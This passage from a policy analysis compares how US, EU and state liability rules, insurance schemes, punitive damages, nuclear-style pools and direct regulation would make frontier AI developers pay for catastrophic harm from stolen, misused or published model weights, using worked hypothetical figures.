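Similar bills are before legislatures. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law over defective design, missing warnings and broken promises about safety. Congress does not appear to have passed it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) takes a similar approach. It would also make a business that materially changes a system liable as if it were the developer.

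### The European product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Injured people must prove the defect, their damage and the causal link between them, but not fault. If they have a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can presume a defect if the company refuses, or presume causation if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

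A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must take cybersecurity requirements into account. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a security update while it still controlled the product.

Under the Directive, a company's liability stays the same if a defect and someone else's act together caused the damage. The Directive's introductory text gives the example of an outsider who exploits a weakness in a product's security. If the model was defective and the defect helped cause the harm, an attacker's crime would therefore be a much weaker defence in Europe than in most American courts.

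That rule may not apply to stolen weights. A manufacturer is not liable if it shows that it did not put the product on the market or into service, a defence that fits an unreleased model almost perfectly. If the thief took the weights of a model already on sale, the victims could argue that the model was on the market, but the developer could reply, probably with the better argument, that the stolen copy was never put on the market.

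The Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A model published by a volunteer group would be exempt, but one whose weights a company published to attract paying customers might not be.

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have dealt with claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to what its system did. Victims of an attack would still have had to show that the model's answers contributed to the weapon. Without the directive, negligence claims over AI in the EU depend on the separate laws of the 27 member states.

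### The Illinois bill to shield developers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), SB 3444, would instead have limited developers' liability. A developer would not have been liable for a "critical harm" unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled" through a CBRN weapon.

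In return, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on the model, and follow the protocol before release. The protocol would have to describe how the developer protected its unreleased weights, but the bill set no minimum level of protection. A developer could also qualify by accepting the EU's code of practice or by giving a federal agency access to test its models.

In the earlier hypothetical, the developer secured its weights only to SL2 and a bribed engineer copied them. If its protocol had promised no more than SL2, the bill could have shielded it from liability to the victims even if it had been negligent. The victims could have recovered damages only by proving recklessness, for instance with evidence that managers had knowingly ignored warnings that SL2 was inadequate. The bill also required the developer to follow its protocol only until the model's release,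 so a developer that relaxed its security afterwards might have kept the shield. It was unclear how the shield would apply to a model stolen before release, since one condition was a report published at release.

The threshold would also have had a perverse effect. If a weapon killed or seriously injured 99 people and caused less than $1 billion in damage, the victims could have sued for negligence, but with one more victim, none of them could have. The ARCH Act does almost the reverse, making claims easier once 100 people have died.

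OpenAI supported SB 3444. Munis reported that its spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The company hoped state laws would inform a national framework. The bill would have lapsed once federal rules covered the same ground. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said liability for highly dangerous activities doesn't usually depend on the company's state of mind. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

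The critics have the stronger case. Illinois would have given up most negligence claims over mass deaths in return for published safety plans. Those plans are useful, but California already required them from large developers when Illinois was considering the bill, so the leading companies mostly had to publish them anyway.

The Illinois Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). BillTrack50 (2026) still listed that as the last action in July. The state instead passed SB 315, the audit law, which contains no such shield. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315.

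### How California's SB 813 lost its immunity

California's SB 813 also began as a way to limit liability. Under the first version, private organisations approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models. A certified model's developer would have had a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The certifiers would have had to address CBRN threats and model theft, but the defence would still have protected a developer whose carelessness allowed a certified model to be stolen.

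The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) summarizes the arguments for and against the bill. A group of academics and civil-society experts supported it, arguing that AI changes too fast for ordinary regulators and that independent experts could update safety standards more quickly. Immunity was meant to give developers a reason to take part. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts could already take good standards into account, and that victims shouldn't lose their rights if a certifier's standards were poor.

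The committee's analysis warned that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards, and that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers once they had a certificate. It also noted that Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

The bill's author agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care unless there was evidence to the contrary. Later amendments removed the presumption too. Governor Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. That version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California until January 2028 to set up a system for recognising expert auditors, but developers don't have to use them.

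The signed law gives no immunity. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer whose weights were stolen could show the jury a favourable audit of its security, and the victims could show that the audit missed the weakness the thief used. Failing to meet one of the new standards does not by itself make a developer liable either. Courts already treat industry standards in much the same way, so the law may affect lawsuits mainly by producing better evidence.

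### How each rule treats the three routes

The answers below assume that the victims can prove the model made a difference.

| Rule and status | Stolen weights | Misuse through an account | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence (current US law) | Liable if poor security was unreasonable and the crimes don't break the causal link | Liable if filters or monitoring were unreasonable, with the same problem over crime | Liable only if publishing, or the testing before it, was unreasonable |
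| Abnormally dangerous activities (current US law) | Probably not liable | Probably not liable, because the danger lies in misuse | Probably not liable, for the same reason |
| ARCH Act (model bill) | Probably liable, with no time limit after the theft | Liable, unless the crime breaks the causal link | Liable for foreseeable harm within five years of release |
| Product liability (current US law) | Probably not liable, because the developer didn't sell the copy | Possibly liable for a design defect, if the model is a product | Possibly liable, but the attacker's changes may be a defence |
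| Frontier AI Product Liability Act (model bill) | Possibly liable, with poor security as evidence of a defect | Liable if weak safeguards made the model defective | Liable if the model was defective; foreseeable changes are no defence |
| EU Product Liability Directive (products marketed after 9 December 2026) | Probably not liable, because the copy was never on the market | Liable if a defect contributed, despite the attacker's crime | Same, but non-commercial open-source software is exempt |
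| Illinois SB 3444 (not passed) | Shielded unless reckless or intentional; unclear for unreleased models | Shielded unless reckless or intentional | Shielded unless reckless or intentional |
| California SB 813 (signed) | No shield; an audit counts as evidence | No shield; an audit counts as evidence | No shield; an audit counts as evidence |

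## Paying for losses larger than the company

The threat of damages makes a developer more careful only up to the amount it can pay. In the earlier negligence example, a security programme costing $200 million a year was worth $4 billion a year to society if an attack would cause the $10 trillion pandemic. Suppose that the developer could pay at most $100 billion before it went bankrupt. The programme cuts the yearly risk of an attack by 0.04 percentage points, so the developer's own saving in expected damages is only:

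0.0004 × $100 billion = $40 million a year

The programme would cost the developer five times the $40 million a year it would save in damages, and even that saving assumes that victims would be certain to win in court. Fewer thefts would also prevent $80 million a year in lost business, but that would bring the developer's total saving to only $120 million. The sums below leave out the $80 million. The developer would have to be able to pay $500 billion before the threat of damages alone justified the programme.

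Several remedies could change this sum. The table uses the same invented probabilities throughout.

| Remedy | Developer's yearly saving from the $200 million programme | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $40 million | Victims always win |
| Punitive damages for near misses | $200 million | Near misses are four times as common as catastrophes |
| Compulsory insurance | $48 million | A $20 billion policy, priced accurately |
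| Industry pool of five developers | $40 million, plus $160 million for the other four | Each can pay $100 billion |
| State backstop | $4 billion | The state charges an accurate fee for the risk |
| Liability limit as a reward for good security | $50 million | The limit is far below $100 billion |
| Direct regulation | The penalty it avoids | Inspectors would notice a breach |

### Which developers could pay

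Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examined whether developers could pay a $20 billion liability, which he takes to be the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily afford it and that many start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to pay if their investors put in more money.

His figures are from 2025, when OpenAI was valued at $300 billion. By September 2026 it was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg. But no developer could pay $10 trillion. A valuation isn't cash, and OpenAI's would probably collapse if one of its models had helped to cause a pandemic.

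Trout concludes that other problems, including the race for market share and overconfident founders, matter more than companies' inability to pay full damages. He asks whether the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and suspects that they wouldn't. If he is right, changing how much money a company has at stake may achieve less than one would calculate, and inspections or direct orders may achieve more.

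### Punitive damages for near misses

Punitive damages are money that a court awards on top of compensation, to punish or deter. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using them to charge developers for catastrophes before they happen. If attackers used a stolen model to make a pathogen that killed three people and then died out, the developer would owe the families compensation for their losses, plus an amount for the pandemic that might have followed. Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that the aim is for companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

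Suppose that near misses are four times as common as catastrophes. The developer could not pay $9.9 trillion of the pandemic's cost, so it would have to be charged about $2.5 trillion for each near miss to make up the difference. It can't pay that either, but losing all of its $100 billion each time is enough to change its decision. The programme would prevent four near misses for every catastrophe, which adds $160 million a year to the original $40 million in expected savings and just covers the programme's cost.

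There may not be that many near misses. In the example, the stolen model turns 5% of attempted attacks into catastrophes that would not otherwise have happened, so another 20% would have to end as near misses that victims could prove in court. A patient group that strikes only once may give no warning. Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that his method would not work for dangers unlikely to produce "warning shots".

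The constitutional limit on punitive damages is at least as serious a problem. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. If a near miss caused $50 million in losses, a $100 billion award would be 2,000 times that. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that courts would have to guess how closely a small harm was related to a catastrophe, and that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good security.

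### Compulsory insurance

An insurance requirement would guarantee victims some money and make the developer pay a yearly premium against an unlikely loss. Weil wants the required amount to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. But if the developer had to carry $20 billion of cover on top of its own $100 billion, the programme would save it only $48 million a year, even if the insurer passed on the whole saving in lower premiums.

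An insurer could still require cheaper precautions. One is the rule from the negligence example that a second person must approve any copying of weights. The rule costs $2 million a year, and it would save an insurer with $20 billion at stake the same amount in expected losses.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its mistakes. Trout thinks the right kind of insurer could more than offset this through inspections and safety research. He proposes a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, that would insure a few of the largest companies, and only against catastrophes. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurer, though he says it did not fund the research.

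### What insurers cover now

A developer's ordinary policies may cover faulty software, injuries or data breaches. Few mention AI, and courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. Trout reports that brokers therefore expect these policies to pay for most of the small AI losses seen so far. Insurers have begun to limit this cover. In 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, announced generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies.

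Insurance covers catastrophes much less well. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and critical infrastructure failures. A standard clause in the London market also excludes losses from chemical and biological weapons, and many insurers added exclusions for infectious disease after Covid-19. Cyber policies may pay to investigate a theft of weights, but they usually exclude bodily injury. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks.

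Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI, mostly for everyday failures such as chatbot mistakes. The amounts are small compared with the losses discussed here. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although another source told the paper the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 0.3% of what the developer in the example could pay from its own assets.

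Governments already support insurance against terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, many American insurers stopped offering it, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. The government now pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, until the industry's total losses reach $100 billion in a year. The programme doesn't exclude biological weapons, but insurers may exclude them from terrorism cover if they also exclude them from the rest of the policy. The programme also doesn't apply to professional liability insurance, which includes policies for a technology company's errors, so it would do little for people suing a developer. Britain's equivalent, Pool Re, covers damage from chemical and biological attacks, but it insures commercial property, not a developer's liability.

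### How nuclear power pays for accidents

In the 1950s American companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident could ruin them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the companies' liability and guaranteed compensation for victims up to that limit (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, *The Price-Anderson Act*, 2021). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* lists the amounts as of July 2025.

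| Source of money | Amount | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million | $0.5 billion |
| Payments by every reactor in the scheme after an accident | About $158 million for each of 95 reactors | $15 billion |
| Surcharge if that runs out | About $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |

Nuclear companies owe at most just over $16 billion in total for an accident, and Congress must decide whether to provide relief beyond that. Insurance for a site costs an average of $1.5 million a year, but most of the $16 billion would come from payments that the industry makes only if there is an accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that these payments fall equally on all large reactors, so a well-run plant pays as much as the one that had the accident.

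The scheme also channels claims to the operator. If a faulty valve caused the accident, the operator's cover would pay even if the valve's maker was to blame, because the U.S. Code's *§ 2014. Definitions* extends that cover to anyone who may be liable. Victims therefore don't depend on the valve maker's finances. The Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, and the Vienna Convention, which has members on several continents, go further and generally allow claims only against the operator.

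Insurers can pay victims quickly. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they gave evacuated families cash for living expenses. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the private insurance available at the time, although the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

The Paris system provides much less money. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), it requires at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the operator's country and €300 million from the member countries together.

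### Sabotage, theft and war

Under both conventions, a nuclear operator is liable without fault, so it must pay for an accident caused by terrorists or saboteurs even if its security was excellent. However, it is not liable under either convention for an accident directly due to armed conflict, civil war or insurrection, even if its security was poor. Kierans and colleagues claim that operators are liable for the acts of third parties when security is poor, but they cite no authority, and liability under the conventions does not depend on the quality of security.

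American law has a similar effect but works differently. The Price-Anderson Act covers incidents caused by theft or sabotage but excludes claims arising from an act of war. State law mostly determines who is liable, but if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares a serious release of radiation an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators may have to give up the defence that they were not at fault.

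The comparison therefore supports a stronger rule than Kierans and colleagues propose. Under the nuclear rules, a developer would have to compensate people harmed with its stolen weights, up to a limit, no matter how well it had guarded the weights. But victims might get nothing if a foreign state stole the weights and used them in a war.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A reactor accident happens at a known place, and radiation measurements can usually show where the material came from. A weapon made with a stolen model could appear in any country, years after the theft, with nothing in the pathogen to identify the model. The original Vienna Convention of 1963 partly dealt with such delays in nuclear cases. It covered accidents involving stolen nuclear material, but barred claims more than 20 years after the theft. That time limit works for a physical object, which can be in only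 one place, but a thief can copy model weights many times, and recovering one copy would not show whether others remain.

The delay also complicates insurance. If the theft happened in 2027 and the attack in 2035, the parties could argue over which year's policy should pay, and the developer might no longer exist. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts similar disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

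Nuclear accidents are also more local. When one reactor fails, the owners of the others can usually still pay. A pandemic would hit every developer, insurer and government at once, and $16 billion would cover less than 0.2% of a $10 trillion loss.

### Sharing the loss among developers and the state

Developers could copy the nuclear industry's pool and agree to share the cost of any attack made with one member's model. If five developers could each pay $100 billion, victims could collect $500 billion. The careless company would still save only $40 million a year by improving its security, but its four partners would save $160 million between them. The combined savings would just cover the cost of the security programme, so the partners would have a reason to demand it or help pay for it.

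AI developers would need a way to check on each other. American nuclear companies do this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, notes that the institute once got a utility's senior executives removed by sharing warnings they had ignored. This kind of checking may be harder for AI developers, because inspectors who could judge a company's security would learn information useful to its rivals and to thieves.

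The government could cover losses that companies cannot pay. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on the estimated risk. Experts, including the developers, would supply the estimates through a survey designed to reward honest answers. The government could spend the fees on safety research.

An accurate fee would solve the problem in the example. The developer would pay $4.95 billion a year without the security programme and $990 million with it, saving far more than the programme would cost. But nobody can estimate the risk accurately enough to set that fee. Under the assumptions in the earlier worked example, the fee without the programme could be anything from about $30 million to $178 billion a year.

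A simpler fee might have no effect on security. Trout points out that the government used to charge reactor owners according to their plants' maximum power, which gave them no reason to run the plants more safely. His own proposed fee would depend partly on computing power. Unless it also fell when a developer improved its security, it would give developers no reason to make those improvements.

### The SAFETY Act

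The United States already limits liability for some products meant to prevent terrorism. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, a company can ask the Department of Homeland Security to review a product or service, such as a scanner or a stadium's security plan. If the department approves it, the company's liability after an act of terrorism can't exceed the insurance the department requires it to carry, and victims can't claim punitive damages. A higher level of approval gives the company a defence that victims can overcome only by showing that the company committed fraud or wilful misconduct when it applied for approval.

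Courts have rarely tested these protections. In 2018 the casino company MGM sued more than 1,000 victims of a mass shooting in Las Vegas, arguing that its security contractor's approval under the Act protected MGM from their claims. The parties settled for $800 million without a ruling on that argument.

A developer might seek approval as an anti-terrorism product for the system that protects its model weights, although the frontier model itself is not such a product. The resulting liability protection would depend on a government review of whether the system worked, unlike the liability shields some legislators have proposed for AI developers.

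The reward would still be too small. Without the security programme, the developer in the example expects to pay $50 million a year in damages (0.0005 × $100 billion), so even complete immunity would be worth no more than that, a quarter of what the programme costs. Immunity is worth little to companies that couldn't pay for a catastrophe anyway.

### The dispute over caps

Price-Anderson's stated purpose in the U.S. Code is "to protect the public" and to encourage the nuclear industry. Supporters of liability caps say a cap can do both. They argue that insurers will not sell unlimited cover, so a cap makes it possible to require insurance, which gives victims guaranteed money instead of a claim against a bankrupt company. Trout argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that bankruptcy limits liability anyway, so the law should set a higher limit and ensure that the money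 is available. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful.

Critics reply that a cap makes victims or taxpayers bear part of a private business's risk. Kierans and colleagues point out that limiting liability doesn't limit the damage. If the developer in the example had a $16 billion cap, the security programme would save it only $6.4 million a year, and victims would lose access to $84 billion that the developer could have paid.

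Unlimited liability doesn't guarantee payment either. Japan put no limit on what the owner of the Fukushima reactors owed after the 2011 disaster, but the company needed government support to pay more than 10 trillion yen in compensation. That is several times the cap under the American Price-Anderson Act, so a similar cap would have left victims to bear most of the loss unless the legislature voted to cover it.

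A cap set above what the developer could pay, with insurance or a pool to fund the difference, therefore leaves victims better off than bankruptcy would. A cap below that amount subsidises the developer. Trout's $200 billion cap would improve on the $100 billion the developer could pay, but the security programme would still save only $80 million a year, so the cap alone would not give the developer enough financial reason to fund it.

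### Requiring the security directly

A regulator could order the developer to adopt the programme. The order would work if breaking it cost more than obeying it. If inspectors had a 50% chance each year of catching a developer that skipped the programme, the penalty would have to exceed $400 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low, while the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be enough for a company with more than about $13 billion in yearly turnover. The power to stop a company from training or selling models would be a strong threat even to a company with little money.

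*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view that liability should only fill gaps until regulation is in place. Its case for liability over fixed rules assumes that a company faces the full cost of its risks. But no developer can face the full cost of a pandemic, and attempts to simulate that exposure depend on frequent near misses or on estimating a risk that nobody can measure. A mistaken order to adopt the programme would waste $200 million a year, whereas a mistaken risk fee could be billions of dollars too high, or too low to have any effect.
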